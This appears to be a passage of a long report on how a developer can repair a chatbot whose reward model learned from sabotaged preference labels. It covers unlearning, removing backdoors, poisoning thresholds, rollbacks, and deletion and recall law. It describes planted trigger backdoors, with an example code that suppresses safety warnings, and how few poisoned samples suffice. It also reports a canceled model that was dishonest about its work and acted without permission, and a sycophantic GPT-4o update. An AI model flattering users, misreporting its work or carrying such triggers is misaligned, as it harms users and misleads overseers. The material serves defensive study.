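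The chatbots' answers to new prompts beat the SFT model's 63% to 71% of the time before the repair and 72% to 80% of the time afterwards. One of the two judges was the same reward model used to pick out the bad answers, which could have favored the method, but GPT-4's judgments also showed an improvement in every case.

The penalty for drifting from the old chatbot turned out to be essential:

| Share of comparisons that the repaired chatbot won against the old one | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
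|---|---|---|
| Badly answered prompts only | 69% to 81% | 83% to 92% |
| All 500 prompts | 62% to 79% | 32% to 51% |

Without the penalty, the repair looked better on the prompts it was meant to fix but made the chatbot worse overall in nearly every test. A developer that checked only its ibuprofen prompts would have missed the overall decline.

These results show that the two-phase method can improve a chatbot, but not that it removes a saboteur's influence. The experiments had no retrained model for comparison, and some of the improvement may come from the extra fine-tuning. The method is also designed to keep any benefit the removed pairs had on other prompts, so it isn't meant to reproduce a retrained model.

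For S's pairs, the developer can skip the search and probably the first phase too. By the earlier estimate, retraining the reward model takes only 661 of the 96,600 GPU-hours in the simplest case, so approximating that step saves almost no computation. It makes more sense to retrain the reward model exactly and save computation on the chatbot. The second phase used about 3% as much data as the original reinforcement learning. If computation fell in proportion, this phase would take roughly 2,900 GPU-hours instead of 95,900.

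The fine-tuning can reliably correct the chatbot's behavior only on the kinds of prompts it covers. If no prompt contains "ref. 7714", the chatbot may keep the backdoor even though the new reward model is clean. The developer should therefore include S's prompts, which contain the code whether or not anyone has noticed it.

### Newer methods and larger models

Supporters of unlearning can fairly reply that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and that methods have improved. Some of their best evidence comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), which studied six language models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The models had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. One trigger made a model switch to French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB".

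To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the models on ordinary web texts, inserting the backdoor's trigger into 1% of them and letting each text continue normally. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were mostly enough. Copies of the models trained on web text without triggers kept their backdoors. This is consistent with Pawelczyk and colleagues' explanation that clean data doesn't correct the right weights.

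A developer could do something similar by having trusted workers judge S's pairs again and training the reward model on the corrected marks. In the two-weight example, correctly marked pairs with the code would push θ₂ up from −5. The push would fade near 0, where the model treats prompts with the code like any others, so this method has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent.

Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant its own backdoor and remove it, in the hope of also removing unknown ones.

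*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this idea. Planting a harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning the harmless one then removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four original backdoors, planting erased only about 36%. Unlearning one known backdoor still removed 52 of the 60 others, but a developer wouldn't know about the eight that remained.

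*BackFlush* (2026) also adds data and then removes it. A version based on gradient ascent eliminated backdoors but made the models less useful, while one that rotates the model's internal representations kept them useful. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses checkpoints saved earlier in training. Its method did better than standard methods given the same checkpoints, in a test on a benchmark of invented facts with a 1-billion-weight version of Llama.

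Even with larger models, the side effects of unlearning can depend on the order of the training data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion weights on four datasets in sequence, changing only the position of the dataset that taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. They then tried to unlearn that dataset with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of NPO. The models' loss of accuracy on math problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

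Unlearning was usually slowest when the forget set came last in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the refusal data had come first and by only 2.9 when it had come last. This is likely to make a vendor's labels harder to remove, because they usually enter near the end of training.

Yu and colleagues also proved a limit for a simple linear model. If two copies learn the same data in different orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, the difference between their predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both copies are meant to match the same retrained model, so as they diverge, they can't both end up close to it. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, which a developer with good records should have.

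Unlearning is easier to justify by its speed than by its completeness. If a chatbot is giving dangerous drug advice, a quick fine-tune that prevents most of it is worth doing while the developer prepares a proper retraining run. The developer should describe the fine-tune as a partial fix.

The evidence is still thin for the models that developers actually sell:

| Study | Largest language model | What the experimenters tried to remove | Compared with a retrained model? |
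|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 355 million weights | Planted poisons | Yes |
| *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback* | 7 billion | Misleading preference pairs | No |
| Bouger and colleagues | 8 billion | Planted backdoors | No |
| Yu and colleagues | 14 billion | Examples of refusals | No |

The only study in the table that compares unlearning with retraining used the smallest language model. None of the four studies planted altered preference pairs and traced their effect through a reward model into a chatbot, although this case matters most after a vendor compromise.

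### How to tell whether unlearning worked

Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing an unlearned model with one retrained using the same settings but without the forget set. If full retraining costs too much, a developer can use a smaller retraining study or the last checkpoint from before the forget set entered training, provided it discloses the substitution. Triantafillou and colleagues add that the comparison should cover several random seeds for both the unlearned and the reference model.

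The developer can start by checking the unlearned reward model's loss on S's pairs. In the invented measurements used earlier, reward models had an average loss of 0.36 on these pairs when trained with them and 1.00 when trained without them, so the unlearned model's average should be near 1.00. At 0.5, it would still retain much of what it learned from S, and at 3.0, it would have learned to contradict S's marks, including the sound ones. The developer should also compare the losses pair by pair, because high losses on sound pairs can offset low losses on altered pairs and leave the average near 1.00.

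It also needs prompts that S's workers never wrote. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorized math solutions, which could refuse to reproduce any of them and still keep the general skill it gained. Likewise, a chatbot could give the right answer about ibuprofen and still leave out warnings about other drugs.

Some of the data's influence reappears only when the model is modified after unlearning. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten information by fine-tuning a model a little more or by storing its weights at lower precision. To check for this, the developer can make the same changes to the unlearned and retrained models. If only the unlearned model starts omitting warnings again, the method hid the influence without removing it.

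Published scores often leave out comparisons with a retrained model. TOFU, a popular benchmark, includes one, but Yoon and colleagues point to later papers that used TOFU without it and counted any failure to reproduce an answer as forgetting. A model that refused every question would score well on that measure. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) includes a retrained model in its tests on preference data but measures forgetting with a membership test, which may not be sensitive enough on its own.

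The developer can't directly test whether S's backdoor still works because it doesn't know the trigger. But it can train a small chatbot with a scaled-down version of its training process, planting its own backdoor in some preference pairs. After unlearning those pairs, it can compare the small chatbot with one retrained without them. The full-size chatbot might still behave differently, as the results for ResNet-18 and GPT-2 suggest. Making the same comparison at full size would require retraining the full-size chatbot, which would leave the developer no reason to keep the unlearned version.

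## When only part of the bad data has been identified

An audit of subcontractor S's work may find only some of the altered labels. Suppose it finds 1,600 of the 2,000 altered pairs. The other 400 remain among the 198,400 pairs that the developer keeps, about 0.2% of the data. The developer has to repair its model without knowing which pairs these are.

Corrective unlearning means undoing the effect of manipulated data when only part of it has been identified. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, introduced the term and a simple measure of how much the developer knows:

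identified fraction = manipulated examples found / all manipulated examples

Here it is 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.8. A method succeeds if the model again answers correctly on the kinds of input the manipulation affected and stays accurate on everything else.

Approximate unlearning instead aims to match a model retrained without the forget set. A model retrained without the 1,600 known pairs still learns from the 400 unknown ones. If those 400 are enough to teach it the altered behavior, unlearning that matches it perfectly fails to remove that behavior. Retraining is normally the most reliable remedy, but here it can do worse than a rough adjustment that uses the known examples to find and weaken whatever the altered data taught.

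### Retraining with 80% of the bad data found

Goel and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of manipulation. In the first, they added a small white pattern to the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the dataset, and gave them all the same label. The classifier learned to give that label whenever the pattern appeared. In the second, they swapped the labels on half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. They chose this test partly to represent outsourced annotation, where a dishonest worker can change the labels but not the images. On the dataset with cats and dogs, they had to mislabel 10% of the images to get a clear effect.

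They then gave each repair method a randomly chosen list of between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images. Retraining without the identified images worked best when the list was complete. In the white-pattern test, it brought no improvement with less than 80% identified, and 80% wasn't enough to remove the effect. With 80% identified, 100 manipulated images remained, or 0.2% of the dataset, the same share as the 400 pairs left over from S. The trends were similar when only 0.2% of the images had been manipulated from the start.

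With the swapped labels, however, retraining worked steadily better as the identified fraction rose, so even a partial list was useful. The 80% result that people tend to remember from this work applies to a hidden trigger. Swapped labels are probably closer to what most dishonest labelers do.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how regular the corruption is. If all the bad examples share a pattern, a model can learn the pattern from a few of them and apply it to every input that contains it. If someone mislabels images at random, each mislabeled image left in the data mostly affects the model's answer for that image.

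The invented reward models used earlier behave the same way. If every altered pair contains the code "ref. 7714", training on the 400 leftover pairs still moves the weight that handles the code, and no sound pair counteracts this. The weight may move less than it did with 2,000 altered pairs.

Now suppose the altered marks go against safety warnings on ordinary prompts, where 70% of the marks would otherwise favor the warning. Swapping 2,000 of 200,000 marks lowers that share by one percentage point. Finding 80% of the swapped marks leaves 400, which lower the share by 0.2 points, so it removes about 80% of the damage.

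### Methods that need fewer examples

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter far more for the forget set than for the other data, did much better on the white pattern. Goel and colleagues found that it removed the pattern's effect with only 10% of the manipulated images identified. The effect was concentrated in a few weights, some of which mattered about 800 times as much for the identified images as for the rest. With the swapped labels, no weight mattered even 200 times as much for the identified images, and SSD brought no improvement.

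In the white-pattern test, SSD also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on unaffected images, by 8.9 percentage points for a dataset with ten classes and by 3.3 points for one with a hundred.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) attributes much of this damage to two problems. SSD's estimates of which weights matter are noisy, so it sometimes shrinks weights that the model needs. Choosing how much to shrink weights is also hard, because the usual check is accuracy on the remaining data, which still contains unidentified bad examples. When a repair works, the model stops giving the bad labels on those examples, so its measured accuracy falls even though the model has improved.

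Potion uses a less noisy estimate and a different stopping rule. It shrinks a few more weights at a time and stops when the model's accuracy on the false labels of the identified bad images has dropped to a fifth of its original value. The table gives averages over both datasets, with 0.2% to 2% of the images manipulated and 10% to 100% of those identified. The middle column compares each method with a model retrained without any of the bad images.

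| Method | Share of the effect repaired | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | None |
| Retraining without the identified images | 40.7% | None to speak of |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 points |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 points |

A classifier with a trigger still gets some of the affected images right, so its accuracy on them isn't zero. SSD's losses sometimes reached 20 points. With just one bad image identified, Potion still repaired 68% on average, while SSD did nothing. Potion took about 11 seconds on the smaller dataset, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

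These results are impressive, but they all concern triggers. When Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues added swapped classes and random mislabeling to the tests, Potion often ruined the model. They proposed a method called REM, which adds spare neurons to the trained network. It first weakens what the network learned from the identified examples. It then trains the network on all the data again while steering the bad examples' influence into the spare neurons, and finally deletes those neurons. Averaged over the three kinds of corruption and ten identified fractions, the results for a small image classifier were:

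| Method | Correct on the corrupted images | Correct on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM used the same settings throughout, which matters to a developer that doesn't know what kind of alteration it is dealing with.

Two other recent methods need less information. One, from Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues' *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), uses a gradient saved at the end of training to find the weights to reset, then fine-tunes the model on the remaining data. It worked on a small image dataset with 100 poisoned images even when only ten had been identified, which is surprising because the fine-tuning data still contained the other 90. On a second dataset, an older method that had done poorly in Goel and colleagues'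 tests performed better, so the ranking of methods is still unsettled.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents a method for developers who no longer have the training data. The method uses a small set of corrupted examples, which can come from elsewhere, to estimate the direction in which the corruption moved the weights, and then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. It worked better on pretrained models than on ones trained from random weights, which is an encouraging sign for language models.

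All the corrective results above come from image classifiers, so how well these methods would repair a reward model is largely a guess. Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB, a method that pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, worked well on medical scans with only two possible labels, even when few of the bad images had been identified. If one of two labels is wrong, the other must be right. A preference mark also has only two possible values, so pushing a reward model away from the 1,600 known bad marks might repair it too. The developer would still have to repair the chatbot afterwards.

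### Whether 400 altered labels matter

A leftover share of 0.2% may still be harmful, because the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

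The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. In supervised fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered far more than their share. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

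By that standard, 400 leftover pairs would be more than enough. But the figure of 250 doesn't apply to preference data. Each poisoned document contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish for the model to imitate, while an altered preference pair may contain two ordinary answers and one false label. Writing gibberish is also an unusually simple behavior. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of bad examples mattered and their share didn't, but in its fine-tuning experiments the hidden behavior never took hold with fewer than 750. A large amount of sound data doesn't necessarily weaken a hidden trigger, and this probably does apply to preference data, though that is an inference because Souly and colleagues didn't test it.

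Experiments on preference data usually report the share that was poisoned. *GREAT* (2025) says that earlier attacks succeeded with 1% to 5% of the data, and *SAFER* (2025) cites one attack that used 0.5% and another that flipped 0.3% of the labels. The leftover 0.2% is a little below all of these, but it may do more than a fifth of the damage of the original 1%. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work in which the effect of poisoned preference data was log-linear, so it wasn't proportional to the share.

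The effect of bad labels seems to depend heavily on how they are used in training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered preference pairs that contained a trigger phrase. With direct preference optimization, altering 2% of the pairs made the backdoor work reliably. When the pairs were instead used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, altering 5% had almost no effect on its own. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes the effect of preference labels on the final model as indirect and hard to predict, and cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker may need many bad pairs.

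Even models trained directly on the labels don't always learn everything in them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) altered 10% of the pairs to favor answers with a negative attitude towards AI. The trained models preferred those answers on nearly all the altered pairs, but showed the preference only partly in the answers they wrote for new prompts.

Vendors that supply more than one kind of label are an exception. Sanderson and colleagues found that altered pairs did affect the larger models through a reward model if someone had also altered some of the supervised fine-tuning demonstrations. Preference training on sound data had seemed to remove the backdoor from those demonstrations, but the altered pairs brought it back. If S also wrote demonstrations, the developer should therefore trace those before deciding that 400 pairs are too few to matter.

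The developer also shouldn't rely on later training with sound data to remove the effects that remain. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, more clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some behaviors planted in pretraining survive post-training on entirely clean data.

For a chatbot trained through a reward model, 400 leftover pairs probably wouldn't be enough on their own to create a working backdoor. That is reassuring if the labeling was merely careless, but it is a weak reason to keep the pairs if someone altered the labels on purpose, especially when removing them takes so little effort.

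### Estimating what remains

The developer in the example knows that it has found 80% of the altered pairs only because the example is invented. A real developer would know that it had found 1,600 altered pairs, but not that there were 2,000 in total.

A random check of S's remaining 4,400 pairs can give a rough estimate. Trusted workers judge 300 of them again without seeing the old labels, along with 300 pairs from other vendors, because honest labels contain mistakes too. If the workers disagree with 13% of honest labels, they should reject about 39 of the 300 pairs from other vendors and about 63 of the 300 from S. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred and would suggest roughly 400 altered pairs, with a wide margin of error.

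The developer can also use the 1,600 known pairs to test a reward model retrained without them. If the new model still prefers the altered answer in most of those pairs, it must have learned that preference from the remaining data. This test works even if nobody has noticed the trigger.

The check and most of the repair methods depend on the known bad pairs being typical of the unknown ones. Goel and colleagues ensured this by choosing at random which manipulated images to reveal. Auditors who look for bad labels by reading them will mostly find the obvious ones, and the 400 they miss may be the subtlest or may have a different purpose. Random checks are therefore more useful than their size suggests, because the bad pairs they find are more likely to be typical of the rest.

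### When deletion brings out a hidden effect

Deleting part of the data can also cause new harm. Di and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can prepare training data whose harmful effect stays hidden until the developer removes a certain part of it. The developer would then trigger the harm by trying to fix the model or by honoring a request to delete some data.

There is no public sign that anyone has done this to an AI developer through a labeling vendor, and it would take careful planning and some control over what gets deleted. Still, the possibility is a good reason not to accept a list of bad labels from S, or from anyone who might have helped S, as the whole forget set. It is another reason to test the retrained model thoroughly, even if the old one passed every test.

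### Deleting proven bad labels or everything S touched

The developer can delete only the labels it has proved to be bad, or it can delete everything the compromised party touched. Deleting everything largely avoids the problem of an incomplete list of bad labels.

| What the developer deletes | Pairs deleted | Sound pairs lost | Altered pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proven bad labels | 1,600 | 0 | 400 |
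| Everything S touched | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Everything from vendor V | 30,000 | 28,000 | 0 |

A simple comparison helps to choose between the first two rows. Once the 1,600 are gone, deleting the rest of S's pairs is worthwhile if:

400 × harm from one altered pair > 4,000 × benefit from one sound pair

So removing the rest of S's pairs is worthwhile only if an altered pair does more than ten times as much harm as a sound pair does good. If S's workers were careless, a wrong mark roughly cancels out one correct mark on a similar question, so the developer should keep the rest. If someone at S planted a trigger, the harm could easily be more than ten times the benefit. The benefit is also small, since leaving out 6,000 random pairs barely lowered accuracy in the invented retraining test.

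The same comparison is usually a reason not to delete everything from V. Suppose the developer fears that 24 of V's other 24,000 pairs are altered. Deleting all 24,000 would then be worthwhile only if an altered pair did about a thousand times as much harm as a sound pair does good. Pairs that plant a trigger might do that much harm, but as few as 24 are much less likely to plant one. Deleting everything from V makes more sense if an intruder had access to V's own systems.

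Broad deletion can also miss data, because it depends on records of who made each label. If some of those records are missing, the developer again has an incomplete list. Neither policy removes derived data.

The developer can also keep S's remaining 4,400 pairs and have trusted workers judge them all again. At the rates used earlier, this would take 220 hours and cost $13,200. This keeps the topics S covered in the dataset, and correct marks on pairs that contain the code may protect against a trigger better than deleting those pairs would. The workers need the option to reject a pair, in case S wrote two bad answers.

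## Repair after deployment, its cost and the choice of remedy

A developer that finds S's altered pairs before releasing the chatbot can retrain it in private and lose only time and computation. After release, people keep using the faulty version during the repair. Customers and others may also have used it to build models the developer doesn't control.

### What deployment adds

The harm to users depends on how long the repair takes:

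bad answers before the repair = answers per day × share that are bad × days until the repair × (1 − share that a filter catches)

Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions a day about medicines, and S's pairs make it leave out a necessary warning in one answer out of a thousand. If retraining and testing take 60 days, users get 60,000 bad answers. A filter that catches 90% of them cuts this to 6,000 if it is switched on immediately, and each day of delay adds 900.

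Customers may have fine-tuned the chatbot on their own data. A company that adapted it for hospitals, for example, started from the affected weights, so its version has probably inherited the fault. Repairing the original doesn't change the hospital version, and the company can't simply move its fine-tuning to the repaired chatbot, because that training adjusted the old weights. It has to repeat the training and the tests, and it may no longer have the data. If the fine-tuned versions run on the developer's servers, the developer can at least list them and warn their owners.

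Other descendant models were trained only on the chatbot's answers. Some of their makers never asked permission, so the developer has no list of those models. They are usually less urgent to address than fine-tuned copies because, in most experiments, traits pass only weakly between different base models.

Downloaded weights are the hardest to deal with. A developer that has published weights can take down the file, withdraw the license and post a warning, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. A hosting site can find exact copies by their content hash, but compressing the weights, merging them with another model or training them further changes the hash, and the new file often has a different name.

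Warning owners of downloaded copies about a backdoor may also help attackers. If the developer has discovered that the code "ref. 7714" triggers it, they need the code to test their models, but publishing it lets anyone turn off the safety warnings in copies that nobody repairs. The developer can tell large customers privately first and publish the code later. That doesn't help anonymous downloaders, who may have to settle for advice to stop using the model.

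The repaired chatbot is a new model, so the developer has to repeat its safety tests, and the model may fail them. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the release after testing. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Nothing suggests that a vendor's data was the cause, but a model retrained to remove S's pairs could fail in the same way. If each attempt costs $2.4 million and has an independent 80% chance of passing, the developer needs 1.25 attempts and $3 million on average.

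Finally, the developer has to tell its customers. A useful notice lists the affected versions and their dates in service, describes the known behavior, and explains how to test for it and what to do with fine-tuned copies. In some cases the developer must also notify regulators.

### Which costs have published figures

| Cost | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Searching for the bad data | $30 to $500 in computing to score one dataset in Rosser and Lee's experiments |
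| Retraining | About $193,000 in computing to redo the reward model and reinforcement learning for OLMo 3; rarely any for the largest commercial models |
| Unlearning | Computing time for small models only |
| Rollback | About 24 hours for GPT-4o, but no cost in money |
| Safety tests of the repaired model | None found |
| Harm to users before the repair | None found |
| Customers' own retraining and testing | None found |
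| Notices, customer support and legal work | None found |
| Fines | Legal maximums only |

Most published cost figures are for computing, which may be the smaller part of the total. If 200 customers each spent $20,000 repeating their fine-tuning and tests, the total would be $4 million, about twenty times the figure for OLMo 3. The developer pays little of this unless its contracts require it to, so it can easily leave this cost out of its decision.

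### Measures for the first few days

Before choosing a permanent remedy, the developer can limit the harm by restricting what the chatbot does. For example, it could stop the chatbot from answering questions about drug combinations, or remove an agent's ability to send email and spend money. Restrictions work even against an unknown backdoor, because a chatbot without access to a bank account can't transfer money out of it, whatever the trigger. Users lose the restricted features in the meantime.

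Filters are less disruptive. A second model can check each answer about medicines for a missing warning, as long as it wasn't also trained on S's pairs. The developer can also list phrases that are common in S's prompts but almost absent from everyone else's, and hold back any incoming request that contains one. This could catch "ref. 7714" before anyone understood what the code did, but it would miss a trigger made of ordinary words.

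Changing the system prompt is quicker still, and OpenAI did this to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex. But it works only where the model's developer writes the prompt. Many business customers write their own, as does anyone running downloaded weights. Developers also can't rely on an instruction to override a backdoor.

The last quick measure is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version of the model. It can remove the fault completely, but only if the developer has a version from before the fault.

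### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI had such a version when an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, went wrong. Human judgments helped push the model in the wrong direction, though no labeling vendor was involved. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case in detail.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. It often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one update. The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

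User ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

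Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations had shown no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
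|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27 | Monitored users' reactions and concluded that the model was misbehaving |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but not how many talked to the faulty version.

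The rollback was quick because the previous version was intact and had been serving the same users only days before. OpenAI already knew how that version behaved and had trained it without the new reward. Rolling back undid every change in the update, so OpenAI didn't have to identify which one caused the problem first. It continued to investigate afterwards. The rollback also removed whatever the update had improved, at least for a while.

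Even under these conditions, OpenAI took a full day to make the switch because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It has since said it will treat faults in a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when those faults are hard to measure.

### When there is no clean version

A labeling vendor often works for a developer for years, so the fault may be older than every recent version of the chatbot. Suppose the developer in the running example has released four:

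| Version | Released | Connection to S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2025 | None |
| 2 | August 2025 | S's pairs trained its reward model |
| 3 | February 2026 | The same reward model scored its answers |
| 4 | September 2026 | New reward model, but fine-tuned on answers from version 3 |

If the developer discovers the problem in December 2026, returning to version 3 or 2 would bring back a model with a more direct connection to S. Only version 1 is clean, but it is almost two years old. It lacks later safety training, its knowledge is out of date, and customers' software may no longer work with it. If V had supplied S's labels from the start, no version would be clean.

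The developer could still use version 1 for a narrow purpose, such as questions about medicines, if that version gives better warnings there. The developer could also send those questions to another company's model. For everything else, it would have to patch, unlearn or retrain.

### Deletion orders in the United States

The law can limit a developer's choice of remedy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, which CyberScoop's *Forcing companies to delete their algorithms* describes as a requirement to delete products built on data that a company shouldn't have used.

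The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. According to Mintz (2024), the order covered "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum to delete facial recognition technology that it had improved with improperly obtained photos. Locke Lord (2024) lists later orders against Rite Aid, X-Mode and Avast that covered models built from biometric, location and browsing data.

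The phrase "in whole or in part" would cover the reward model and the chatbot if applied to S's pairs, however small the pairs' influence. But the orders are a poor precedent for a vendor compromise because they dealt with a different kind of wrongdoing. As Gesser, Rubin and Gressel explain, Cambridge Analytica had collected people's information without the necessary notice and consent. The developer in the running example bought labels that workers had made for training, and someone at S falsified them. That makes the labels bad but doesn't mean the developer obtained them improperly.

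The answer could change if V had built its prompts from patients' records without permission. A developer that knew about the sabotage and told customers its model was unaffected might also face a deception case, though the deletion orders described here aren't based on that theory.

The FTC also seems less inclined to order deletion than it was. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford note in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026) that the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid the same day. The settlement required neither payment nor deletion.

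OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. After the settlement, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the facial recognition models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The deletion came twelve years after the transfer and depended on Clarifai, which was not a party to the settlement and which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing.

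*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), a law review article, compares deletion orders with product recalls and argues that they often work badly because so many parties contribute to an AI system. After a vendor compromise, a deletion order against the developer could shut down a service that thousands of businesses rely on while leaving every downloaded copy of the model in use.

The FTC is now looking at AI safety more directly. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports demands for information in October. A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and it doesn't require a company to change its models.

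### Recall duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering a vendor compromise, but its clearest duty, in Article 20, doesn't apply yet. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions or medical devices. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

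These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, a law firm, sets out the new dates:

| Rules | Date they start to apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 |
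| Commission enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 |

Once Article 20 applies, it could well cover altered labels. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, including, where appropriate, attempts to manipulate their training data. A hiring system trained on sabotaged labels might fail that requirement. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but a customer could build a high-risk system from it.

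An exemption for older systems could discourage repairs. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. If retraining counted as a significant change, a company that repaired an old system would take on all the new duties, which it could have avoided by leaving the system alone. The provision doesn't mention retraining, so regulators or courts may have to decide whether it counts.

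The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include most large chatbots, already apply. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply with the Act.

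*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use the European Commission's complaints channel for downstream providers (2026) if they think the model's provider has broken the rules.

Article 93 of the Act could now apply to a vendor compromise, but only a serious one. A backdoor that let attackers take over a widely used agent might be a systemic risk. Missing warnings about ibuprofen probably wouldn't be, although they could lead to injuries. A bad batch of labels does not in itself violate the Act.

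After several incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11, 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had taken a much milder first formal step on August 24, when the AI Office, its part that supervises these models, sent providers its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

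Even a recall can't retrieve weights that strangers have downloaded.

### Comparing the remedies

Apart from the GPT-4o rollback, the speeds below are rough estimates:

| Remedy | Speed | Cost to the developer | Completeness | Available proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave and monitor | Immediate | Low, unless harm follows | Removes nothing | Tests for known faults |
| Patch with a restriction, filter or prompt | Hours to days | Low | Controls some behavior but leaves the model unchanged | Tests of the patched behavior |
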